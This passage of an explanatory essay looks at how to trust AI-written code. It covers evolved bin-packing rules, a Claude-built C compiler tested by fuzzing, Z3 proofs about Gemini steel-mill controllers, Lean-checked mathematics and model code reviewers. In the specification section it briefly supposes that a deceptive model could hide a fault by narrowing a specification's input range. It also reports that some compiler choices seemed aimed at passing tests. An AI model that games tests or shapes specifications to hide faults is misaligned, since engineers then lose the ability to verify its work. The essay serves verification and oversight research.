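On familiar problems with many items, c14 was almost perfect. But on the twelve collections it needed more than twice the minimum number of bins, and it came last of the ten rules on every one. One of those collections even used a Weibull distribution, the family c14 came from, with different settings.

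The other evolved rules varied. c12 came second overall, behind BestFit, although it didn't win any collection outright. Another FunSearch rule won one collection but finished eighth overall. So a search can produce a rule that performs reasonably well elsewhere, but the search score doesn't show which rules do.

Sim, Renau and Hart also tried to improve c12 by adjusting the numbers in it. They scored each setting on five new problems from c12's own distribution and kept the best. On four standard sets of similar problems, the adjusted version did worse than the original. On one set, the excess rose from 4.19% to 6.06%, the same as BestFit's. This is probably the winner's curse again, with the chosen setting scoring best because it happened to suit those five problems.

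They then evolved packing problems to suit each rule. For nine of the ten rules, they found 100 problems on which that rule used fewer bins than all the others. Someone who chooses the tests can evidently make almost any rule look best. On these problems, the rule that had finished eighth came within 1% of the winner more often than any other, probably because all the item sizes came from the same range as in its training.

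Understanding a rule can show where to expect trouble. Herrmann and Pallez knew that their two-threshold rule does not place an item where it would leave a small gap in a bin, so they could work out that it would stop filling each bin too early if every item were smaller than the upper threshold. With a capacity of 100 and a threshold of 21, it would use about 27% more bins than necessary. c14's formula doesn't reveal such weaknesses, and c14 did so badly on one other Weibull distribution that its results don't fit on Herrmann and Pallez's graph.

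### A C compiler by sixteen copies of Claude

Packing rules are tiny, and c14 came from an early search with an older model. A much larger example is a *compiler* written by a capable recent model, whose developer put great effort into the tests. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into one that gives wrong answers without warning, which is called a *miscompilation*.

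In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. Sixteen copies of the model worked in parallel for two weeks, without internet access or supervision. Each copy ran in an endless loop. It claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no other copy would take the same one, then made its changes, merged them with everyone else's and started on another task. The project cost just under $20,000.

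The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long. It could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the test suites Carlini used.

Tests decided which code survived in Carlini's project, though there was no pool of competing programs as in FunSearch. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests because he thought Claude would solve the wrong problem unless they were nearly perfect. Near the end, Claude kept breaking old features while adding new ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

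Linux was harder because it is effectively one enormous test, and all sixteen copies got stuck on the same bug. Carlini used GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, Claude's compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If it failed, the copy could narrow the selection to find the file responsible. This let the copies work on different bugs.

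Carlini didn't claim that the compiler was finished. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. He also warned that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM and Clang compilers, read the code two weeks later. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he praised it as a competent textbook design. But he thought several choices were made to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly beyond its test suite.

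### What random programs revealed

The compiler's test suites were fixed collections of programs. John Regehr's research group has for many years built tools that write new test programs at random, which is a kind of *fuzzing*. One of them, Csmith, generates a random C program that does a lot of arithmetic and prints a single number summarising the result. Several compilers translate the program, and a script compares the numbers. If two compilers agree and a third doesn't, the third is probably at fault. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, but each program must have only one correct meaning, which is difficult to ensure in C. The C standard lists 191 ways in which a program can end up with no defined meaning.

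In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 bugs that Csmith found over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. One version of GCC got a comparison between 1 and 255 wrong. Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites aren't enough, because they contain too few unusual combinations of ordinary features.

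The same was true of Claude's compiler. It passed 99% of most test suites, but according to the first report of random testing, on the project's GitHub page, it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. It also miscompiled 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a later tool that can compute what number each program it generates should print.

To see how wrong the compiler was, Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen on it in a loop. Each time he found a miscompilation, he used another tool to shrink the program to a few lines, then gave the short program to the coding agent Codex and asked it to fix the compiler and add a test for that bug. One of the short programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. A 32-bit number can be that large only if its type doesn't allow negative values. A compiler that wrongly treats it as a type that does will read the same 32 bits as −937,475,291. Several of the bugs were of this sort, and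 Regehr thought most of them were mistakes you would make if you hadn't read the C standard carefully.

After 11 repairs, an overnight run of YARPGen found no miscompilations in about 200,000 new programs. Regehr then switched to Csmith and found none in another 200,000 or so.

By the 3/n rule, each clean run limits the failure rate on that tool's programs to about 1 in 67,000. The Csmith run is more convincing because Regehr had found all 11 bugs with YARPGen and would have kept making repairs until its programs stopped failing. In a sense, he selected the repairs for passing YARPGen's tests but not Csmith's. Codex could have written repairs that worked only for the short programs it saw, much as GenProg deleted whatever was failing, but such repairs would have failed on some of the 200,000 new programs.

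This is only one person's experiment with a single compiler, but it is some evidence that a language model can repair code far better than the systems of 2015 could. Codex went badly wrong once, when Regehr gave it a short program with no defined meaning, but he noticed and discarded its change.

The result partly supports Lattner, since the compiler did have basic faults that its tests had missed. But if it had been deeply specialised to its tests, 11 small repairs wouldn't have been enough. Regehr says this outcome was by no means certain in advance.

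Nobody had to understand the compiler. Regehr says he doesn't know whether Codex's fixes are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and he doesn't care to understand a compiler produced this way. He still expects it to contain more bugs of the same kind in parts of C that his tools don't cover. The 2011 version of Csmith, for instance, didn't generate strings, floating-point arithmetic or recursive functions. Csmith also produces only valid programs, so it can't reveal whether a compiler wrongly accepts invalid ones.

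A program can pass a very large number of tests and still contain bugs. By 2019, after years of fixes, LLVM could compile a million random programs from the test generator Csmith overnight without a crash or a miscompilation. Another generator, YARPGen, still found bugs in it. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) reports more than 220 bugs across GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. Each generator produces its own style of program, so a compiler can stop failing one generator's tests without being correct.

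### Testing the winner on something new

The simplest remedy for the effects of selection is a set of *held-out tests*, which the search never uses. If the winning program passes all of, say, 3,000 held-out tests, developers can apply the 3/n rule again, because the search did not select the program for passing them.

Held-out tests work properly only once. If the winning program fails and the developers revise it until it passes, the tests have become part of the search. Picking from 20 programs that the developers settled on before running the tests does less harm. By the same calculation as for the million candidates, it only doubles the bound on the failure rate, from 3/n to about 6/n. Repeatedly revising a program in response to particular failures is much worse, and a language model that can see the held-out tests may write code just to satisfy them. The developers should hide the tests,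 and any detailed report of the failures, from the model.

Random testing avoids this problem by creating new tests whenever they're needed. Regehr could keep repairing and retesting because YARPGen could always generate new programs. But it can be hard to know the right answer for a new test. Testers can compare the results of several independent C compilers, but a new heating controller usually has no trusted equivalent. Developers can still run it on random temperatures and check for obvious mistakes, such as heating a room that is above 30 degrees. Without a fuller specification, they can't check this way whether it heats the house sensibly.

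Held-out tests and random tests don't help if they come from the same narrow source as the tests used in the search. c14 would have passed any number of held-out packing problems from its own distribution. Finding its weakness required changing the mixture of items, as Sim, Renau and Hart did. For the heating controller, this would mean trying a house that leaks heat differently, a slower boiler or a thermometer that sticks. The 3/n rule can't quantify the risk in situations that nobody sampled, so choosing *fresh scenarios* takes judgement.

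Knowing how a program was found can help with that choice. The code of c14 doesn't show that FunSearch evolved it on problems with 5,000 items each, but anyone who knew this would have a reason to test it on problems with far fewer. Herrmann and Pallez ran such tests and found that c14, like c12, performs worse than BestFit when there are few items.

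## Can a proof about the program replace trust in its author?

Tests cover only the situations that developers sample, but a proof can cover every possible situation. Duede and Davey argue that people can accept a mathematical proof from a model they don't understand, because a simple checker can go through it line by line. Similarly, if a proof shows that a program can never do a certain kind of harm, its users shouldn't need to know who or what wrote the program.

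### Every input at once

A tester could check the claim that the heating controller never heats a room above 30 degrees by trying it at 30.1, 31 and 45 degrees. But someone who reads the code can prove the claim, because the test for 30 degrees comes before any line that could turn the heater on, and it returns `False` whatever the target is and whether or not the heater was already on. This proof covers every temperature above 30, whereas under the 3/n rule any number of clean tests can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

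Programs called *solvers* can find such arguments automatically. One of the best known is Z3, which Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner introduced in 2008. A solver takes a list of conditions and looks for values that satisfy them all. To prove a property, you ask the solver for a case in which the property fails. If no such case exists, the property holds for every input.

Suppose the property is that the heater is on whenever the room is more than half a degree below the target. The solver receives the controller's rules together with the opposite of the property, which is a gap of more than 0.5 with the heater off. The controller can return `False` in three ways:

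- The room is above 30 degrees. This can happen with a gap of more than 0.5, for example if the room is at 31 and the target is 32.
- The gap is below −0.37, which is impossible if it is also above 0.5.
- The gap is between −0.37 and 0.37 and the heater was already off, which is impossible for the same reason.

The solver reports a room at 31 and a target of 32 as a *counterexample*. Whether this is a fault depends on what people want. Probably nobody needs a living room at 32 degrees, so it makes sense to add the condition that the target is at most 25 and run the solver again. This rules out the first case too, so the solver proves the property. The proof doesn't apply to a house where someone sets the target above 25.

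The solver's conditions also have to match what the computer does. If they represent temperatures as exact numbers, the solver will prove that a heater with a target of 20 stays off when the room cools to 19.63. In ordinary Python, rounding makes the heater come on. Z3 can model the rounding, but this usually makes solving harder.

### Why no tool can decide every case

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property. *Rice's theorem* applies to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

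Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a controller would ever turn on the heater when the room is above 30 degrees. For any program, you could write a controller that runs it and then turns the heater on regardless of the temperature. This controller heats a hot room only if the program finishes, so the tool could tell whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

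The theorem rules out a tool that handles every program, but not proofs about particular programs or tools that sometimes answer "don't know". Programs without loops are the easiest to prove things about because they have a finite number of paths, like the four in the heating controller. If the conditions along those paths involve only adding, subtracting and multiplying by fixed numbers, a solver can always find the answer eventually.

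Loops are harder because they may repeat any number of times. Somebody usually has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that is true on every pass through the loop. For example, in a loop that adds up a list, the running total always equals the sum of the items so far. The solver then checks that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the right answer when the loop ends. A person or a language model can guess the invariant, and a wrong guess fails the check.

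Many controllers read a few numbers, do some arithmetic and return an action, so they are among the easier programs to prove things about.

### A steel mill and 174 programs

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, tried this on programs that control a simulated steel mill. In hot rolling, a heated slab passes between rollers repeatedly, getting thinner each time. Before each pass, the controller decides how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and which of seven speeds to use. These decisions are based on ten numbers, including the slab's thickness, temperature and grain size and the target for each. In a typical job, a slab 100 mm thick at 1,100°C has to end up 10 mm thick at 900°C, with much finer grain. The job ends when the slab reaches its target thickness, or after 25 passes.

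Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for good programs using the simulated mill's source code, its scoring rule and notes on metallurgy. In each round it proposed three strategies in words, wrote one as a Python function and received detailed results from eight practice jobs. The researchers ran 52 separate searches, three of them with a smaller Gemini model. The best program averaged 55.5 points on the practice jobs, compared with 41.0 for a deliberately simple controller that the researchers wrote by hand. On 81 other similar jobs, the program scored 60.9 and the simple controller 46.7.

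Siboni and colleagues then audited 174 programs, 18 from the search that found the best one and 156 from a later series of searches. The audit has five layers:

1. It makes 29 checks on the code's text, looking for things like forbidden imports and divisions with no guard against zero.
2. It works out the range of each quantity. If the slab is between 5 and 110 mm thick and the target is between 5 and 15 mm, for example, the thickness still to remove is between −10 and 105 mm.
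3. It supplies eleven specifications of how a good controller behaves.
4. It uses Z3 to try to prove the specifications for all inputs in the stated ranges.
5. It runs the program on 207 inputs, 200 of them random, to test whatever Z3 could not prove.

The whole audit typically takes a twentieth of a second per program. Three of the specifications are about safety. A program must never make the slab thinner than its target, because the mill can't put steel back. It must never remove more in one pass than the mill allows, and it must never ask for a negative cut. Z3 proved all three for all 174 programs. It had less success with other specifications, some of which are shown here:

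| Property | Proved | Disproved | Left to the tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three safety properties | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thicker slab gets a larger cut | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Finer grain means a longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force means a lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

Z3 left so many cases to the tests because the audit tool couldn't translate parts of the programs, such as choices from a list, into conditions for Z3. That is a limit of this tool and has little to do with Rice's theorem.

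The perfect safety record is less impressive than it sounds. Before each pass, the simulator gives the program a *mask*, a list of permitted cuts that excludes any cut that would exceed the mill's limit or make the slab too thin. The proofs show that every cut on the mask is safe, which is true whichever program chooses the cut. The audit only tests whether a program always chooses from the mask, which the simulator enforces anyway.

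The proofs reveal very little about Gemini's programming, but they describe a good way to build a safe system. If a real mill enforced the same mask, its owners wouldn't have to trust the program to know that the mill would never roll a slab too thin.

The mask doesn't limit force and torque, which depend on how the hot steel responds. On the 81 jobs, the best program exceeded a force or torque limit 13 times, while the hand-written controller did so 4 times. The search penalised these violations, but none of the eleven specifications covered them. Proving that the program stays within these limits would have required a formal description of the steel as well as the program.

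### A slab that stops getting thinner

Siboni and colleagues also tried the programs on 42 jobs outside the range of the search, such as thicker slabs and thinner targets. The program with the best search score failed to finish five of them, and the hand-written controller failed to finish two. One of the five was a 100 mm slab with a target of 2 mm. With shorter names and a few omissions, this is how the program chooses its cut:

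```python
left = thickness - target
if 0 < left <= allowed:
    return finish(left)
if grain > 2 * target_grain:
    strain = 0.8
elif grain > target_grain:
    strain = 0.4
else:
    strain = 0.1
cut = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
```

Here `allowed` is the largest cut on the mask. If the program can remove everything left in one pass, it does so. Otherwise it chooses a cut based on how coarse the steel's grain is.

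1. After several passes, the slab is 5.400015 mm thick, so 3.400015 mm is left to remove.
2. The mask works in tenths of a millimetre, so the largest permitted cut is 3.4 mm.
3. Since 3.400015 is greater than 3.4, the program skips the finishing step.
4. The grain is already fine enough, so the strain is 0.1. The cut works out at about 0.51 mm, and the program asks for 0.5 mm.
5. The simulator ignores any cut below 1 mm, so the slab stays 5.400015 mm thick.
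6. Everything is now as it was in the first step, and the program asks for 0.5 mm again until the job runs out of passes.

A cut of 3.4 mm would have brought the slab within 0.000015 mm of its target.

The full program also has a branch, labelled "conservative", that would split the remaining work into two passes. This branch never runs because the finishing step already handles every case it was meant for, but a reader might mistake it for protection against this sort of problem.

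The stall doesn't violate any of the eleven specifications. The program never makes the slab too thin, which is all the first safety property requires. A program that always asked for a cut of zero would satisfy all three safety properties. Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which forbid bad events, from *progress* (or liveness) properties, which require that something useful eventually happens. Siboni and colleagues had no progress property. They suggest requiring the program to ask for at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm is left and the mask allows a cut of 1 mm. The request for 0.5 mm breaks this rule.

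The proofs assumed that the target was between 5 and 15 mm, so they wouldn't have applied to a 2 mm target even if the rule had been on the list. But the program has the same weakness inside that range. With a target of 5 mm, it sets the cut to 2.0 mm when the slab is 7.00 mm thick and only 0.7 mm when the slab is 7.05 mm thick, so the new rule could have exposed the fault.

Someone would still have had to find such a case. Proving the rule, unlike proving the safety properties, requires following how the program picks its cut, and the audit tool can't yet do this for the best program. That leaves the 207 tests, 200 of them random. The case arises only when the slab is already thin and its grain is fine enough. By a rough count, a random input from the audit's ranges meets both conditions about once in 6,000 tries, so the random tests would probably have missed it.

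### Sixty-three proofs about the wrong program

Running the audit on 174 programs exposed five defects in the audit tool itself. Two of them made 22 programs look unsafe when they weren't, and two others caused crashes. The fifth led to false proofs. The tool has to translate each program into conditions for Z3, and it sometimes met a line that it couldn't translate. A simplified program of this sort might be:

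```python
cut = 0
cut = pick_from_mask(mask, wanted)
return cut
```

The tool couldn't handle the second line, so it skipped the line and kept the old value of `cut`. Z3 therefore received a description of a program that always returns zero, and correctly proved that such a program never takes a smaller cut from a thicker slab. Because of this defect, the tool reported the property as proved for 63 programs and disproved for 45 others. One of the 63 was the best program, which does take a smaller cut at 7.05 mm than at 7.00 mm.

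The formula for the rule that finer grain means a longer wait was also wrong. It compared a fixed expression with itself, so Z3 proved it for all 174 programs. With the correct formula, Z3 proved the rule for 98. The repaired tool treats anything it can't translate as unknown and leaves it to the tests.

All the errors were in the questions given to Z3, not in its answers. A check's *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for its result to be reliable. For the safety proofs, this includes Z3, the translation, the formulas for the three properties, the input ranges, the code that builds and enforces the mask, and the computer that runs the program. The proofs also assume that the program returns an answer without crashing. Several programs did crash when the mill allowed cuts of up to 60 mm, which was outside the audited ranges.

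The main advantage of a proof is that it keeps Gemini out of the trusted base. People have to be as careful about that base as they would otherwise have been about the program, but they can spread this effort over many programs because the base stays the same.

Designers of proof tools try to keep the trusted base small. In Lean, and in an older family of tools called HOL, only a small core of code can certify a theorem. The rest of the system may be huge and full of bugs, but it can only propose steps for the core to check. A bug there may stop someone from finding a proof, but it can't create a false one. In the steel audit, by contrast, a bug in the translation did create a false proof.

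CompCert, a C compiler whose main steps Xavier Leroy's group proved correct, gives some idea of what proofs achieve in practice. Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with random programs. They found faults in the parts of CompCert that the proofs didn't cover, but none in its optimising stage, where every other compiler they tested had errors.

### Checking each output instead of its producer

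In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee described a way to run code from strangers safely, which they named *proof-carrying code*. One of their examples was a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network messages a user is interested in. For speed, it runs inside the core of the operating system, where a malicious program could do a lot of damage. Their method has four steps:

1. The operating system publishes its rules, such as which parts of memory a filter may change.
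2. When a filter arrives, the system uses the rules and the filter's code to work out a formula that, if true, guarantees that the filter obeys the rules.
3. The supplier provides a proof of that formula.
4. The system checks the proof and runs the filter only if the proof is valid.

Finding the proof can be hard, but the supplier does that, and checking it is quick. If someone tampers with the filter on the way, the system works out a different formula, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still works, the altered filter also obeys the rules, so the tampering doesn't matter. None of this depends on trusting the supplier, who could be a criminal or a language model.

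*Translation validation* applies a similar idea to compilers. A validator checks each translation as the compiler produces it, using a solver to search for an input on which the original and the translation behave differently. This is often easier than proving that the compiler translates every program correctly, which took Leroy's group years for CompCert. Regehr could find the sign errors in Claude's C compiler only when a random program happened to contain a large enough number. A validator could take the code for a single division and search for any number that makes the original and the translation give different results.

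Whoever writes the validator has to describe exactly what both languages mean, and loops are still difficult. Alive2, a validator for LLVM that Regehr helped to write, follows each loop for only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss errors that appear only after more iterations.

When a program is translated into another language, the original serves as the specification. For Bun's move from Zig to Rust, the question would have been whether the two versions differ on any input, and they do, for example on a text with an odd number of bytes. Someone who asks a model for a new heating controller has no original to compare it with.

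People can also check a program's outputs without proofs. Siboni and colleagues picked four complementary programs, ran all four in the simulator for each new job and kept the best result. Four programs from the best program's own search finished 41 of the 42 unfamiliar jobs, and four from the later series finished all of them. Nobody had to know whether any one program was reliable, because the simulation showed which plan worked for each job. However, this method requires trusting the simulator, and a real mill may not behave exactly like it.

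### Models that write proofs with their code

Proofs about programs take a lot of labour, which has limited their use, but language models may change this. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs that meet them, along with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The three sets contain different problems, so the percentages don't show exactly how much harder one language is than another.

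Verus and Lean also divide the work between author and tool differently. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) explains that Verus turns the program and its specification into formulas, which Z3 checks using hints from the author, such as invariants. In Lean, the author generally has to spell out more of the argument.

On an older set of tests, in which models restore missing hints to Dafny programs, Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds that the 96% counts every problem solved by at least one of the models, and that the best single model reached about 89%. The higher figure is arguably more relevant to someone who needs a verified program, because they can try every model and keep whichever proof passes. Models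 have improved since those experiments.

A success rate of 27% is much less of a problem when a checker rejects the failures. If the checker is sound and the specification is complete, no incorrect program passes, no matter how poor the generator is or how many candidates it tries.

A search can still exploit an incomplete specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. GenProg similarly passed weak tests by deleting code.

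### What Lean checks in model-written mathematics

OpenAI has tried this approach on a large scale in mathematics. On 1 August 2026 it published ten results by an internal version of its model Astra, each with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. This is no reason to doubt the Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that readers who want to know what the proofs establish can check twelve formal statements instead of the 249-page paper.

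On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, with results on a broad range of open problems. The results came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

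A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

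Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the ones without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Those failures would help a reader judge how often the model writes a convincing argument that is wrong, which matters only for the results without Lean proofs.

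Lean checks a formal proof of a formal statement, and the accompanying article may contain a different proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof to translate into Lean that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. ChatGPT's Lean version used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original proof was sound.

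Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of the same kind in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one step, the article bounds a function using four additional derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and reaches a weaker conclusion by a different argument. They say the Lean proof doesn't show that the article is right, but they don't claim that the article is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI responded that its models might have found two distinct proofs.

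A proof about a program applies to the code and the formal property, but not to the comments or the model's explanation of how the code works. An engineer who relies on a wrong explanation to adapt a verified controller can easily break it.

### Reading the specification instead

Even a flawless proof is only as useful as the specification. The specification may leave something out, and if a model wrote it, people seem to be trusting the model again. The usual reply is that a specification is much shorter than the program and easier to read, so people can check it themselves.

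Having people review the specification while software checks the proof has considerable advantages. The steel mill's missing rule fits in one sentence, and an engineer who doesn't know Python can judge whether it is sensible. The same eleven specifications were enough for 174 programs, and would be enough for thousands more. Organisers of mathematics tests already divide the work this way. On Lean's public leaderboard, for instance, new problem statements must go through careful review, but software checks the submitted proofs.

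But a short text can still be wrong. Epoch AI's *announcing frontiermath erdos* introduces 68 open problems for AI systems to solve in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of the statements, and Epoch had an AI write the other 18. They are fairly simple and passed Epoch's first review, but its staff say they aren't Lean experts and that there may be errors. If a statement is wrong, a model could prove it without solving the intended problem.

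A reader of a specification also has to look for what it leaves out. The requirement that a rolling program should finish the job was easy to overlook, like the unchecked quantity in Braz and colleagues' experiment. People may well find gaps in a specification more reliably than faults in a program, since there is usually less to read, but this seems to be untested. Some specifications are long, such as one for a C compiler, which has to define the whole C language.

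An error in a formal statement can also make a proof succeed trivially. Suppose someone reversed the limits on the steel mill's target thickness, requiring it to be at least 15 mm and at most 5 mm. No input could satisfy both limits, so no counterexample could exist, and Z3 would prove every property of every program under that assumption. Anyone can check for this error by asking the solver for one input that satisfies all the assumptions.

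Developers can test a specification by trying to satisfy it with a useless program. The program that never rolls the slab meets all three safety properties, so those properties aren't enough. The empty-list program shows the same about the sorting specification. Neither test requires trusting whoever wrote the specification.

Having one model write both the program and the specification is riskier. If the program doesn't account for thin slabs, the same model may also leave them out of the range of targets, and the proof will then exclude the cases that go wrong. A deceptive model could hide a fault by narrowing the range, and "5 to 15 mm" wouldn't look suspicious to someone who had never thought about a 2 mm target. It would be safer for the mill's engineers to write down what they need, including the thinnest steel they expect to make, before they read the model's specification.

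## Can another language model do the reading?

Even when engineers write the specification themselves, it won't list every way a program can go wrong, so somebody still has to read the code. Often that reader is now another language model, as it is for most pull requests at the company with the doubled target. Model reviewers are quick and don't get tired, but they are as opaque as the models that write the code. How much this matters depends on what they return.

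### A failing input or a clean report

Suppose two models review the heating controller. One reports the rounding fault at 19.63 degrees and gives the values that trigger it. Anyone can run the function with those values and see it return `True`. The report is correct whether the reviewer understood binary arithmetic or guessed.

When another model reviews the code and finds no problems, its verdict can't be run, so people can judge it only by how often the model finds faults of this kind in code of this kind. The mathematician with the neural network had to judge the network's answer the same way whenever it classified a map as colourable.

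A reviewer can avoid this by supplying a proof for a checker to accept or reject. Nobody then has to trust the reviewer, just as nobody had to trust Gemini for the safety properties that Siboni and colleagues proved. But a proof needs a formal statement of what is being proved, and nobody has one for "no problems", which covers every possible fault.

A failing input shows what a program does, but somebody still has to decide whether that behavior is wrong. Many review comments don't include an input at all. If a model writes that a function "may fail on an empty list", a developer has to find out whether it does. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, suggest asking the model for a corrected program and running the same tests on the original and the correction, which makes it easier to spot reported faults that the code doesn't have.

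### How many faults model reviewers find

Four sets of measurements from 2026 test models in increasingly difficult situations. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve models short chip designs with their specifications and asked whether each design was correct. Each of the 114 specifications had one correct and one faulty design. The models saw one design at a time and couldn't run it. Most of the faults were real mistakes by models that write chip designs.

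*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) took 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked review agents to comment on that pull request. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with 1,000 bugs in five programming languages. Its agents could explore the whole project and run the code, and a bug counted as found if one of an agent's top five comments identified it.

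In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search 20 whole projects, as they stood at the start of 2025, for 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The agents weren't pointed to any particular change.

| Measurement | Real faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmud: one short design | At least 96.5% for 11 of the 12 models | 2% to 59% of correct designs rejected |
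| Pereira and colleagues: one pull request | About 33% for the best agents | Not measured directly |
| Yang and colleagues: one pull request, with the project to explore | 71.9% for the best agent | Not measured |
| Paina and colleagues: a whole project | 20.8% at most | About 15% of the reports that judges could settle |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the models and the bugs differ. They also go out of date quickly. In the pull-request test with 1,000 bugs, the best model from February 2026 found 47.7%, and the best from July found 71.9%. The July model also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a strong argument for using it alongside human review. But performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

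False alarms matter more than they might seem to, because most code that reviewers see is probably correct. Mahmud's test had equal numbers of correct and faulty designs. Suppose instead that 50 designs in 1,000 are faulty, and that three of the models keep the error rates he measured:

| Reviewer | Faulty designs caught | Correct designs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
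| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48 | 17 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50 | 125 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 559 | 8% |

All three models catch nearly all the faulty designs, but an engineer who used GPT-4.1 would have to recheck 608 of the 1,000. If every rejection came with an input on which the design fails, a computer could dismiss most of the false rejections without the engineer.

The judges that assessed the whole-project search were also models, and they worked roughly this way, with instructions to produce a working demonstration of each reported bug. Paina and colleagues graded 180 of the reports by hand and agreed with the judges on 93% of those that both could settle. So most reports were real, although few described bugs that the maintainers fixed during those 18 months.

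The absence of a reported problem was much less informative. When Paina and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to audit each project in a single session, it reported 86 problems across all 20 projects and found 0.6% of the known bugs. After they split the files into 740 smaller jobs, the same model reported 3,472 problems and found 7.9% of the known bugs. More than a sixth of the entries in the first report matched known bugs, but an owner who read it as a complete list would have been badly misled.

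A high score for useful comments can mislead in a similar way. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but that the tool detected only 8.1% of the known bugs.

Teams could estimate how far to trust a clean report by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer misses. The planted faults need to be realistic. On the same 42 chip designs, the twelve models in Mahmud's study missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, each made by changing a single operator. Nobody in these four studies planted faults designed to escape a model's notice, so the results are little evidence of how often a reviewer would miss faults that an author hid deliberately.

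### Two reviewers who each miss one fault in ten

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, but if they miss the same faults, together they still miss 10%.

Engineers had the same hope for programs long before models reviewed code. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether the versions would fail independently by having 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not consult each other, and Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed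 200 random tests.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, but at least two of them failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

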